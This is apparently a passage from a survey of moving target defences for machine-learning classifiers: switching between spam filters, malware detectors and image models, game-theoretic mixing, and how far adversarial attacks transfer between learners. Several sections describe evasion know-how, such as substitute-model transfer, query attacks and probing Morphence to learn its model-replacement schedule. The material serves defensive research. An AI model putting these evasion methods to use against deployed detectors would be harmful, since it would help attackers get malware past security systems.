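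Without an attack, switching raises the error rate from 1.6% to 3.8% because each filter has only half the attributes. Based on the figures from the first version, switching is worthwhile if the filters are under attack more than about a tenth of the time.

Colbaugh and Glass also tried a schedule that used the more accurate filter two-thirds of the time. It did worse than choosing filters with equal probability, particularly against strong attacks, which supports the theorem. The work with Zage added a malware test. *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2013) reports that switching outperformed standard static methods in both of its case studies.

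The spam test makes the filters easier to attack separately than they might be in practice, because the simulated attacker changes the combined attributes directly, while a spammer can only edit the message. Adding one word can shift many combined attributes at once, including some that each filter uses. Colbaugh and Glass also did not run the two filters at the same time, so the results cannot show whether switching between them is better than comparing their answers.

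### A game with unequal learners

A small game shows how much accuracy can be lost by choosing between learners with equal probability when the learners differ. Suppose learner A is right on 95% of inputs normally and 60% when attacked, while learner B is right on 90% normally and 70% when attacked. The attacker can't see which learner is in use and can attack only one, without affecting the other.

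If the defender uses A with probability *p*, the accuracy in per cent is

60*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 30*p* when the attacker attacks A, and

95*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 25*p* when the attacker attacks B.

The attacker chooses the attack that gives the lower accuracy. Using A more often raises accuracy against an attack on B but lowers it against an attack on A, so the defender's guaranteed accuracy is highest where the two accuracies are equal. That happens at *p* = 20/55, or about 36%, where the accuracy is 79.1%.

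| Share of the time A is in use | Accuracy if A is attacked | Accuracy if B is attacked | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 67% | 70% | 86.7% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 82.5% | 75% |
| 36% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 0% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

Random switching can guarantee nine points more than B, the best single learner. With equal probabilities, the guaranteed gain falls to five points. Using the more accurate learner two-thirds of the time, as in the Sandia experiment, eliminates the gain.

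B is used more often than A because its accuracy falls less under attack. As with the attributes of unequal quality in the 2019 game, each learner's share is inversely proportional to its drop in accuracy, which is 35 points for A and 20 for B. If an attack lowered both learners' accuracy by the same number of points, equal probabilities would be right, however different their normal accuracies. If an attack brought both down to 50%, A's share would be 47%, which fits the Sandia theorem's case of strong attackers. The rule fails if one learner is more accurate under attack than the other is when left alone, as the good attribute was in the earlier example.

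With no attack, the optimal mixture classifies 91.8% of inputs correctly, about three percentage points lower than A alone. The gain under attack also shrinks if an attack on one learner damages the other.

To find the 36%, the defender has to know how accurate each learner will be under attacks that may not have happened yet. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) removes this requirement with a defender that knows nothing about the attackers in advance and learns a strategy from the rewards it receives in repeated play. Sandia National Laboratories' follow-up project, described in *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), also planned to go beyond a fixed rule by computing the best moving defence from a model of the attacker's reactions and the defender's operating costs.

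### Copying a classifier that changes

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analyse how random switching affects an attacker who tries to copy the system. They begin with a defender who has only one classifier. An attacker who collects enough of its inputs and outputs can train a copy with the defender's own learning algorithm. If the algorithm can learn to tell spam from legitimate mail, it can also learn to reproduce the filter as accurately as the attacker likes. The attacker's task is in one way easier than the defender's, because a rule that fits all the outputs, the filter itself, certainly exists.

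Now suppose the defender uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, with a new draw for every input. Where A and B agree, the answers are as consistent as before. Where they disagree, the attacker sees a mixture of answers and does best to predict those of the learner that is in use more often. If *d* is the disagreement rate, the best copy is wrong on a share of inputs equal to

*d* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

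This is largest, at *d*/2, when the two probabilities are equal. If A and B err independently on 5% and 10% of inputs, they disagree on 14%, and the best copy errs on 7%. Since *d* cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, switching between accurate learners does little to confuse anyone trying to copy them.

Vorobeychik and Li tested switching between learners on emails from the energy company Enron. They split the emails' attributes into two sets, trained a learner on each and switched between them with equal probability. The attacker used the same algorithm to copy the result. Switching made the copies less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more messages, because the two learners became more alike.

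In practice the formula may overstate how much the attacker's errors matter, because they all occur on inputs where the learners disagree. An attacker can find those inputs by sending the same message several times. If only one of the two learners blocks a message, the chance that it passes ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so a message that passes all ten times almost certainly gets past both.

Vorobeychik and Li then consider a defender who weighs confusing the attacker against ordinary accuracy. Let *β*, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the copy's error rate and 1 − *β* the weight on the defender's own. If A is the better learner, with error rate *a*, and B has error rate *b*, the defender should use equal probabilities when

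*βd* > (1 − *β*)(*b* − *a*)

and always use A when the inequality goes the other way. With the error rates above, the policy changes abruptly at a weight of about 26%. Vorobeychik and Li had expected the probabilities to shift gradually towards the better learner.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Confusing the attacker is useful only if it prevents errors, so Vorobeychik and Li also model the attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts a single input that one learner misclassifies, such as a piece of malware for one company. The input always works on that learner, and Vorobeychik and Li assume that it works on the other with probability 1 − *d*, the rate at which the two learners agree.

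If the attacker targets A, the attack succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 1 − *d* + *pd*. If the attacker targets B, it succeeds with probability 1 − *pd*. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, so the defender should use each learner with equal probability. The learners' normal accuracy doesn't affect this choice because the attacker has picked an input that the targeted learner gets wrong.

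Equal probabilities are the best choice here, but they hardly help. The attack still succeeds with probability 1 − *d*/2, which is 93% when *d* is 14%. More accurate learners agree more often, so by the same formula they are easier to attack. Vorobeychik and Li call this remarkable but do not recommend using less accurate classifiers. The formula's weak point is its assumption that an attack on A fools the other learner as often as the two agree, because the agreement rate describes ordinary inputs and a message crafted to fool A is not one.

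An indiscriminate attack affects a broad class of inputs, as mass spam does. In the simplest version of the model, an attack on either learner spoils a share *f* of inputs for both. If *f* is 30%, the total error is 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 33.5% with A and 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37% with B. The defender should always use A, because any use of B adds errors.

This conclusion depends on complete transfer. The game with unequal learners also has a broad attack, but that attack does not transfer between learners, and random switching is worth nine points there. Vorobeychik and Li advise randomising against targeted attacks but rarely against indiscriminate ones. Their advice therefore reflects how far each attack transfers as well as how precisely the attacker aims.

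Even with complete transfer, using both learners with equal probability can be better than always using A, because it can divert the attack to B. This requires that the attacker always targets whichever learner is used more often, and that A, the better learner, is easier to attack. With the same error rates, it is enough for attacks on A to spoil 32% of inputs and attacks on B 30%. Vorobeychik and Li think the two percentages are likely to be about equal in practice. If the attacker instead chooses the more damaging attack, the defender should always use A.

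They also analyse indiscriminate attacks that hit correctly classified inputs more often than misclassified ones. These attacks give the defender more reason to randomise, sometimes with unequal probabilities, but using the better learner alone is still usually best.

### Random thresholds

All of these analyses start from a given set of classifiers. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) let the defender choose any classifier. They prove that choosing with equal probability can still produce an equilibrium, but the defender chooses among thresholds on a single score instead of learners with different attributes.

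Their example is credit card fraud. A fraudster gains the amount of a transaction, *M*, if the bank misses it and nothing if the bank catches it. The bank chooses *G*, the average gain it will tolerate, and flags a transaction larger than *G* with probability 1 − *G*/*M*. The fraudster's average gain is then *M* × *G*/*M* = *G*, so all amounts above *G* are equally profitable on average. In practice, the bank draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags each transaction for which 1 − *G*/*M* is at least that high.

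The right *G* depends on the cost of false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau computed it from 284,807 real card transactions. When blocking a valid payment costs the bank 0.6% of the payment's value, the bank flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a *G* of about €70. When the cost is 7.4%, the bank flags the same transaction only about 10% of the time.

Randomly switching between two arbitrary learners may therefore be far from the best way for an array to use randomness. The defender should instead decide how often to stop each input according to what the attacker would gain from it. But the result assumes that the attacker can submit any input and that the defender knows what each one is worth to each type of attacker. A bank can estimate that from the amount of a payment, but it is much harder to estimate what a particular combination of words is worth to a spammer.

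### How often to switch

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) treats what to switch between, how to pick the next option and when to switch as separate questions. The system's administrator often decides the timing. The Sandia theorem also takes the permitted switching times as given, whereas Vorobeychik and Li assume a new draw for every input.

Choosing the learner at random for each input stops attackers from using what they learn about the active learner in their next message. This works best against bulk attacks. A spammer whose message beats only one of two learners gets about half the copies through. But an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying, and will need two attempts on average. In the credit card example, a fraudster who can attempt a €700 payment ten times, with a new threshold each time, has a 65% chance that at least one goes through.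 The bank can prevent these retries by blocking the card after the first detection.

If the defender keeps one learner for a day or a week, an attack on the inactive learner fails for that whole period. But an attacker with copies of both learners can identify the active one by sending a single message on which the copies disagree. Even an attacker who chooses messages at random needs only about seven on average at a disagreement rate of 14%. The attacker can then target the active learner until the next switch. In the game with unequal learners, this lowers the mixture's accuracy to about 66%, which is worse than always using B.

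Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, describe the same race for software that randomises its memory layout. The attacker probes the system, then builds and launches an attack, and a switch helps only if it comes before the attack finishes. They argue that the benefit of switching is often much smaller than expected. A classifier judges a message almost instantly, so a switch has to come while the attacker is still probing or preparing.

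Frequent switching does little against plain trial and error. Suppose an attacker has a separate attack for each of ten learners and tries them one after another. The attacker needs 5.5 attempts on average if the active learner never changes, and ten if the defender draws a new one before every attempt. Anderson and Mitchell's *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses* even reports model settings at which a moving defence made the system less secure.

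The order of the switches also matters. In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014), Winterrose, Carter and colleagues criticise the Sandia model for restricting attackers to targets the defender has already shown them. They simulated attackers who could prepare for any of five operating systems and had to succeed three times in a row before gaining anything. One defender chose among all five at random, while the other rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order.

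FreeBSD shares little code with the other systems, so attacks that work on them rarely work on it. Every run of three systems in the fixed rotation includes FreeBSD, which made the rotation a better defence than random choice in short contests. In longer contests, the attackers learned to concentrate on FreeBSD, and random choice did better. An unusual learner might protect an array in the same way at first, but attackers can work out from a fixed timetable which learner to study.

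Random choice cannot keep a small set of learners safe indefinitely either. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that if a defender picks from three to six known models, an attacker may be able to construct one input that misleads them all. In *Morphence-2.0* (2022), the defender therefore replaces the whole pool of models after a fixed number of queries. Five reserve pools, each limited to 1,000 queries, last for 5,000 queries unless the defender trains more in the meantime. A lower limit gives attackers less time to study each pool but requires the defender to train replacements faster.

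## Rotating malware detectors: do attacks on one learner work on the others?

A switching policy protects an array only to the extent that an attack on one learner fails on the others. Much of the evidence on how often attacks carry over comes from malware detection. *StratDef*, by Aqib Rashid and Jose Such of King's College London, describes a defence that draws one detector from a pool for each program it checks. Its selection rules are meant to keep the pool from filling with learners that share the same weaknesses.

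### How StratDef builds its pool

Each detector reads a list of attributes, each marked 1 if the program has it and 0 if it doesn't. For Android apps, the attributes include the permissions an app requests, the network addresses it contains and the calls it makes to the operating system. For Windows programs, they are all system calls. Rashid and Such used 11,120 Android apps with 58,975 attributes and 39,392 Windows programs with 22,761 attributes. Half the programs in each set were malicious.

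The candidates for the pool come from four algorithms: decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees), support vector machines and neural networks. Some candidates are hardened against manipulation. The most effective hardening method is adversarial training, which adds manipulated malware with the correct label to the training data. Another method blanks out attributes at random. Apart from this blanking, all the candidates for a platform use the same attributes.

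The defender then simulates attacks and mixes the resulting malware with ordinary programs. The share of manipulated malware in the mixture, from 0 to 100%, is the attack intensity. At each intensity, every candidate receives a score:

score = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks malicious programs above harmless ones. One selection rule picks the five highest-scoring models at each intensity. The other picks the best model from each algorithm, in the hope that the algorithms will have different weaknesses.

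### How it chooses a detector

Rashid and Such tried three rules for setting the probabilities. The simplest, the baseline, gives every selected detector the same probability. Another ranks the detectors by score, with 1 for the lowest, and divides each detector's rank by the sum of the ranks to get its probability. With four detectors, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

The third rule solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a set of probabilities before facing a user who may be an attacker or a legitimate customer. Against an attacker, the defender's payoff is 100 minus the attack's evasion rate, which Rashid and Such adjust for the number of working samples the attack produces. For a legitimate user, it is the detector's ordinary accuracy. The attack intensity determines the weight of each case, and a solver finds the best probabilities.

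The solution often involves little switching. In one Android configuration facing the strongest attacker, the probabilities were:

| Attack intensity | Detectors in use |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | adversarially trained random forest, 100% |
| 30–40% | decision tree with blanked attributes, 51%; adversarially trained random forest, 49% |
| 50–100% | adversarially trained decision tree, 98.6%; decision tree with blanked attributes, 1.4% |

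At intensities of 50% and above, this defence uses the same decision tree almost every time. An attacker who beats that tree therefore succeeds nearly every time, whether or not the attack also works on the other learners.

### StratDef's accuracy under attack

At full intensity, when every input is manipulated malware, the best StratDef configuration caught 52.6% of the Android samples and all the Windows samples. StratDef's highest average accuracy over all intensities was 72.7% for Android and 96.2% for Windows. The Windows attacks were weaker because the attacker could only add attributes, while on Android the attacker could also remove some.

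An ordinary neural network caught 7% of the Android samples at full intensity, and an ordinary support vector machine caught 2%. Majority votes among the same pools of models caught at most 30%. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also caught more than 50% on Android and more than 90% on Windows, so most of the improvement may come from the training. Rashid and Such acknowledge that StratDef sometimes performs much like these models, but argue that it still makes choosing a model easier and makes the system harder for an attacker to copy.

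The defender also used the simulated attackers' data to set the probabilities, so this test favours StratDef. In a separate test, the attacker trained a neural network on StratDef's outputs and built malware to fool that network. The defender had not prepared StratDef for this attack, but at most 19% of the resulting Android samples and fewer than 1% of the Windows samples got past it.

### MTDeep, the forerunner

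StratDef uses the same kind of game as MTDeep, a 2018 defence for neural networks that classify images. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) describes MTDeep as choosing at random among three networks for each image, and reports that it raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 0% to 23.8% under a standard attack. All the networks see the same pixels, so MTDeep relies on differences in how they process an image.

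### Four switching defences under attack

Rashid and Such, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, later tested StratDef against new attacks, along with three defences that other researchers had designed for images:

- MTDeep, with five neural networks.
- Morphence, the predecessor of Morphence-2.0, which used four models, returned the most confident answer and replaced the models after 1,000 queries.
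- DeepMTD, which made 20 variants of one network by altering its internal weights. If no more than 60% of them agreed, it treated the input as manipulated.

The comparison included a majority vote, a veto vote in which any one detector can raise the alarm, and a single adversarially trained network. The tests also used a set of newer Android apps, from 2017 and 2018. On unmodified programs, all four switching defences were more than 90% accurate.

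Of the two attackers, one saw only the defence's answers and the other also had its training data. Neither knew that the defence might switch models. In a transfer attack, the attackers built malware to evade their own models, then tried it on the defence. In a query attack, they altered a program step by step and checked the defence's answer each time, using at most 500 queries.

The table gives average evasion rates, with the highest in brackets.

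| Attack | Older Android apps | Windows programs | Newer Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, answers only | 56% (96.3%) | 12.9% (42.3%) | 50.3% (96.1%) |
| Queries, answers only | 72% (99%) | 69% (91%) | 90.3% (100%) |
| Queries, with training data | 84.6% (99%) | 91% (94%) | 79.6% (100%) |

The transfer rates are shares of the samples that had already evaded the attacker's own models, not of all malware. The query averages include results for the defences tested for comparison.

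StratDef did better than most. Fewer than 1% of the transfer samples got past it on the newer Android apps, and query attacks without the training data succeeded about 20% of the time on the older apps. But it was vulnerable to query attacks by the attacker who had the training data. DeepMTD and MTDeep did poorly throughout, so 20 similar models gave less protection than a few different ones.

The veto vote was among the hardest defences to evade, and no transfer sample got past it on Windows when the attacker had only its answers. However, *StratDef* reports that a veto vote wrongly flagged as many as 25% of harmless Android apps. The one-vote alarm that Marques and colleagues tested had the same trade-off.

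The attackers changed lists of attributes and did not run the altered programs. Rashid and Such allowed only the kinds of change that a malware author could plausibly make, which is a weaker check than running the malware. They also compared their own defence, StratDef, with three that other researchers had designed for images, which may have made StratDef look better.

### What repeated attempts reveal

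Rashid and Such submitted each manipulated sample 100 times. In the transfer attacks that used only the defence's answers, samples got past StratDef in an average of 95% of attempts for older Android apps, 53% for Windows programs and 65.4% for newer Android apps. For every other defence, the figure was 100%.

If each detector always gives the same answer to the same file, the repeat rate is the probability of picking a detector that the file fools. A file that fools two detectors, one picked 30% of the time and the other 20%, gets through half the time. The 95% figure could therefore mean either that the attacks transferred to almost every detector or that StratDef almost always used the same one. To find out which, a defender would have to test each file on every detector separately.

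The attackers could also learn how a defence worked by submitting the same files repeatedly. StratDef's answers sometimes changed, which revealed that it was switching between models. MTDeep's answers mostly stayed the same, because the solution to its game used only one of the five networks. DeepMTD, which generates new models only when the system is idle, also gave answers that hardly varied.

Rashid and Such submitted one file to Morphence 10,000 times to find out when it replaced its models. The answer changed between 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so they inferred that the limit before replacement was at most 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows the limit can finish an attack before the models change. Rashid and Such recommend not basing replacement only on the number of queries, because that lets users control the timing.

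### HybridMTD's combination of switching and voting

For each input, HybridMTD picks four of its ten neural networks at random and takes their majority vote, breaking ties at random. Tahayori and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, tweets, network connections and heartbeat recordings. They report that it outperformed randomly switching between single networks under all seven attacks.

The largest difference was on the network data, where the attacker built manipulations against substitute networks. HybridMTD classified 99.84% of the altered records correctly, compared with 43.14% for random switching and 19.55% for a fixed network.

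The first two figures are hard to reconcile. If random switching among the ten networks is right 43.14% of the time, an average of about 4.3 networks are right on each record. At least 5.6% of draws of four networks would then include none that is right, however the correct answers are distributed across records, so the vote could be right at most about 94% of the time. The two tests must therefore have differed in their networks, records or method of selection.

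The test also limits the attacker, who targets only four of the ten networks even in the attacks that assume full knowledge of the pool. A random draw contains three or four of those networks only 12% of the time, and exactly two 43% of the time. The other six networks can usually correct the result unless the attack transfers to them. An attacker who knew all ten networks would have good reason to target them all.

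Some of the attacks were also weak. On the handwritten digits, an undefended network was 98.28% accurate before any attack and about 98% under three of the attacks, so HybridMTD had little to improve. On the tweets, Tahayori and colleagues found that the attacks affected most of the networks, and one standard attack cut HybridMTD's accuracy from 66.1% to 22.18%.

The poisoning tests of HybridMTD also assume that the attacker reaches only four networks. When the attacker flipped half the training labels, HybridMTD was 93.62% accurate on the heartbeat recordings, compared with 61.35% for random switching. A vote can therefore help when most learners have clean data, but the tests do not cover the spammer whose false labels enter the whole array's training data.

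### Transfer in Gmail's file router

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) studies Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify each file's type and choose the right malware scanner for it. An attacker who disguises a PDF as another type may get it sent to a scanner that cannot recognise PDF malware. The experiments measure attacks on Magika, not on the scanners.

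Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. With direct access to the network, Nasr and colleagues could make it misclassify about 90% of files by changing ten bytes. They then trained the same kind of network again from a different random starting point. Ten-byte attacks built on one network succeeded on the other 35% of the time.

Switching between several such networks may help a defender, but the attacker can also train several. When Nasr and colleagues built attacks to fool many substitute networks at once, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Using a different network design reduced transfer further, but adding more substitutes again made the attacks stronger.

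In another experiment, one of two networks was trained so that small changes to a file would affect it differently from the other. This directly targets the similarity that makes attacks transfer, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks developed on a single substitute transferred less often, but an attacker could recover much of the lost success by training more substitutes in the same way.

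Changing which bytes the network reads also helped. The defender shifted each of the three segments by a secret amount of up to a few hundred bytes, so the two networks shared only some attributes. Altering a byte that the second network did not read could not affect it. But attackers who trained thousands of substitutes with different shifts could succeed more than 90% of the time. They could also narrow down the secret positions by sending test files.

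The strongest defence scrambled the bytes with a secret key before the network read them. It used one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. An attacker with 512 substitute networks, each with a different key, succeeded only about 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. One round had little effect on accuracy on unaltered files, but more rounds reduced it considerably. Gmail has since adopted the defence.

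This suggests that an attack on one learner can fail on the others even when they all start from the same bytes, as long as each transforms the bytes with its own secret key. Nasr and colleagues caution that the method may work because file types have very different patterns, and that it could reduce accuracy on harder tasks. The keys also do not protect against every attack, since changing enough bytes at random can still cause errors.

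### Transfer between ordinary and hardened models

The Gmail experiments compare models with similar training. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied pairs in which one model is ordinary and the other hardened. They ran nine attacks on 181 image models, using two standard data sets. All the models for each data set classify the same pictures, so the differences come from their design and training.

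The table gives average error rates. The attacks on hardened models use the one with median robustness.

| Model used to build the attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, hardened target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Hardened | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

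On CIFAR-10, an attack built on an ordinary model raised the error rate of other ordinary models by 71 percentage points, but raised the error rate of hardened models by less than 3. When the attack was built on a hardened model, the error rate of hardened models rose by 9 points. Testing a hardened model only against attacks built on ordinary models can therefore make it look safer than it is.

These results contradict Vorobeychik and Li's assumption that a targeted attack on one learner fools the other as often as the two agree on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, the average error rates of 6.0% and 12.3% mean that an ordinary and a hardened model disagree on at most about 18% of untouched pictures on average. If the assumption held, about 82% or more of the attacks on one model would fool the other, but attacks on ordinary models barely affected the hardened ones.

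Low transfer in one direction isn't enough to make a good pool. Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice between an ordinary and a hardened model as a game, using their measured error rates. For one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the best strategy used the ordinary model 21.5% of the time. This gave an error rate of 36.07%, compared with 36.41% for always using the hardened model. On CIFAR-10, choosing at random brought no gain against the same attack. The ordinary model was so vulnerable to attacks aimed at it that the defender had little reason to use it.

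When the attacker could choose any of the nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of defence might work better, but did not test this.

### Transfer between network intrusion detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) generated eight kinds of manipulation against one neural network that detects attacks in network traffic, then tried them on other detectors. The study used fifteen detection models in all, each using attributes from NetFlow, a standard format for summarising network connections. On average, 41% of the manipulated attacks passed as normal traffic.

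An adversarially trained ensemble of several models reduced this to 3%. The improvement comes from both adversarial training and the use of several learners, so it does not show that adding learners is enough. Alatawi also describes an earlier study that found ensembles were not necessarily more robust than single models, and another that found an improvement.

Most of the learners in these studies share their attributes. StratDef's detectors use the same attribute list, apart from random blanking in some models. The image models use the same pixels, and the intrusion detectors use the same connection records. Only the Gmail experiment with shifted bytes deliberately gave the learners different attributes. The high transfer rates are therefore weak evidence about arrays whose learners have separate attributes, but they show that changing the algorithm or the random seed is often not enough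 to stop an attack from transferring.

### The unequal-learner game with transfer

In the game with unequal learners, learner A was right on 95% of inputs normally and 60% when attacked, while learner B was right on 90% normally and 70% when attacked. When attacks on one learner did not work on the other, the best mixture guaranteed 79.1% accuracy, compared with 70% for B alone. Transfer can remove this advantage of 9.1 percentage points.

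Now suppose that an attack on A also lowers B to 75%, and an attack on B also lowers A to 70%. If the defender uses A with probability *p*, the accuracy in per cent is

60*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 15*p* when the attacker targets A, and

70*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 when the attacker targets B.

| Share of the time A is in use | Accuracy if A is attacked | Accuracy if B is attacked | Guaranteed accuracy |
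|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 70% | 67.5% |
| 36% | 69.5% | 70% | 69.5% |
| 33% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0% | 75% | 70% | 70% |

No mixture can guarantee more than the 70% accuracy that B guarantees alone, because the attacker can always target B. The mixture that was best when attacks didn't transfer now does slightly worse than B alone. Using A up to a third of the time leaves the guarantee unchanged and raises accuracy when there is no attack from 90% to as much as 91.7%.

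Less complete transfer leaves some of the benefit. Let *t* be the fraction of a learner's own loss that it suffers when the attack is aimed at the other learner. B loses 20 points when attacked directly, so an attack on A lowers B to 90 − 20*t*. Similarly, an attack on B lowers A to 95 − 35*t*. The best mixture still uses A 36% of the time, and its guaranteed accuracy is approximately

79.1 − 12.7*t*.

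At *t* = 0.5, the guarantee is 72.7%. The advantage over B disappears at *t* = 5/7, or about 0.71. Attacks transferred between two Gmail networks with different random seeds 35% of the time, compared with a 90% success rate for a direct attack. At that ratio, *t* would be about 0.39 and the guarantee about 74%. That is still four points better than B, but the attacker in that experiment could raise the transfer rate by training more substitutes.

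An attacker can also target both learners at once. We can add to the game without transfer a joint attack that lowers A to 70% and B to 75%. This attack does less damage to either learner than a direct attack, but it works whichever one the defender chooses. The best guarantee falls from 79.1% to 74.2%, with A in use only a sixth of the time. A game that includes only separate attacks on each learner would overstate the guarantee when a joint attack is possible.

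### Choosing the learners

A defender should start with the learner that has the highest accuracy under the attack that hurts it most. A second learner can improve the guarantee only if it is more accurate than the first under that attack. In the example, A would have to be right on more than 70% of inputs when the attacker targets B, regardless of its 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs.

To check this, the defender needs to measure each candidate's accuracy under attacks on each of the others and under joint attacks. The attacker's substitute models should include hardened models as well as ordinary ones. A second learner can be useful even if it rarely disagrees with the first on untouched data, as the image models show, and frequent disagreement does not guarantee that few attacks will transfer.

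Taking the best model from each algorithm, as StratDef does, is an easier way to look for diversity. It performed slightly better than choosing the highest-scoring models regardless of algorithm, but the models chosen either way use the same attributes. Giving learners different attributes could make them differ more, provided the attacker cannot easily alter all the attributes together.

The defender should also check how often the final system switches between learners. If the best solution uses one learner 98.6% of the time, the extra learners use resources but add very little uncertainty for the attacker. Choosing the learners more evenly would make the system less predictable, but it would also send more inputs to weaker learners.

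Even a well-chosen pool of detectors cannot by itself detect that someone is altering a program step by step to get past it. Rashid and Such recommend combining switching with a monitor that looks for suspicious sequences of queries. The defence could then change its strategy while the attacker is still searching for a version that evades detection.

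## PDF and Android malware detectors: disagreement over a single input

If a defender runs every detector on every file instead of switching between them, a split vote can serve as an alarm. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps. When too many members of the array vote against the majority, the system labels the file "uncertain" and sends it to a slower, more resource-intensive analysis.

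### The agreement score

Their main test case was PDFrate, a PDF malware detector they had developed earlier. It is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the training files. At every branch, the training algorithm considers a random selection of attributes and picks the one that best separates malicious files from harmless ones. PDFrate has 202 attributes, including the number of JavaScript objects in the file and the position of its end-of-file marker. Every tree votes on each new file, and the file's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

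Let *v* be the share of votes for one of the two classes. The agreement score is

*A* = 2|*v* − 0.5|.

The agreement score is 1 when the trees are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. In most of their tests, Smutz and Stavrou set the threshold at 50%, so a file with up to 25% malicious votes counts as benign, a file with 75% or more counts as malicious, and anything in between is uncertain.

The score is closely related to the disagreement rate. Two randomly drawn trees disagree about the file with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), which equals (1 − *A*²)/2, or 37.5% at the 50% threshold. As with the disagreement inequality, the defender doesn't need the correct label to know that there are errors, because more than a quarter of the trees are wrong about an uncertain file whichever class it belongs to.

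### Why trees disagree about unfamiliar files

Most of the malicious files in PDFrate's training data contain no fonts, because malware writers had no reason to include text, and many contain scripts. One tree might therefore rely mainly on fonts and another mainly on scripts, and the two would agree on almost every file that resembles the training data. If a new file has the scripts typical of malware and the fonts typical of an ordinary document, the trees will disagree. The training data had few such files, so training did not force the trees to classify them the same way.

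Smutz and Stavrou call the result "extrapolation noise". To check for it, they looked at how 25 of the trees performed on nine kinds of attack. Nearly every tree did better than the forest's average on some attacks and worse on others. No small group of trees was reliable enough to replace the rest.

The argument applies only to manipulated files that are unlike the training data. If an attacker makes a malicious file similar enough to harmless ones on all the attributes, the trees will all classify it as benign.

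### Ordinary documents

Smutz and Stavrou collected 110,000 PDF files from the web and email traffic of a real network and set 10,000 aside for retraining. Antivirus scans run months later flagged 273 of the remaining 100,000 as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou tested two versions of PDFrate. The Contagio version was trained on a public collection of 10,000 files, half of them malicious. The University version was trained on more than 100,000 files, and the list of those files is not public.

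| Files and verdict | Contagio version | University version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, benign | 98,076 | 99,217 |
| Harmless, uncertain | 1,611 | 455 |
| Harmless, malicious | 40 | 55 |
| Malicious, benign | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious, uncertain | 19 | 0 |
| Malicious, malicious | 254 | 273 |

The Contagio version labelled about 1.6% of files uncertain, and the University version labelled 0.46% uncertain. Most of the errors a majority vote would have made were among these files. With the Contagio version, a majority vote would have raised 243 false alarms, and 203 of those files were labelled uncertain instead.

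Adding the new verdict did not help find any ordinary malware that a majority vote would have missed, because all 273 malicious files had more than half the votes. An analyst who checked all 1,630 uncertain files from the Contagio version would have found 19 malicious ones. All 455 uncertain files from the University version were harmless. Checking uncertain files is worthwhile mainly if someone is trying to evade the detector.

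### Files altered to look harmless

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov had already attacked PDFrate by making malicious files resemble harmless ones. Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attacks with 100 files that the Contagio version of PDFrate confidently classified as malicious before the changes. The attacker always knew which attributes PDFrate used. In some tests, the attacker also had its training data, knew that it was a random forest, or both.

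| Attacker's further knowledge | Would pass a majority vote | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Algorithm | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Algorithm and training data | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

When the attacker had full knowledge, 33 of the 100 files passed as benign, compared with 10 or fewer when the attacker knew less. A majority vote would have failed badly in every case, so the attacks were strong enough to change most of the trees' votes but usually not to make the trees agree.

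The files built with full knowledge of the Contagio version were much less successful against the University version, where only seven passed as benign. Both versions use the same attributes, so the difference comes from the training data. Smutz and Stavrou recommend keeping the training data secret.

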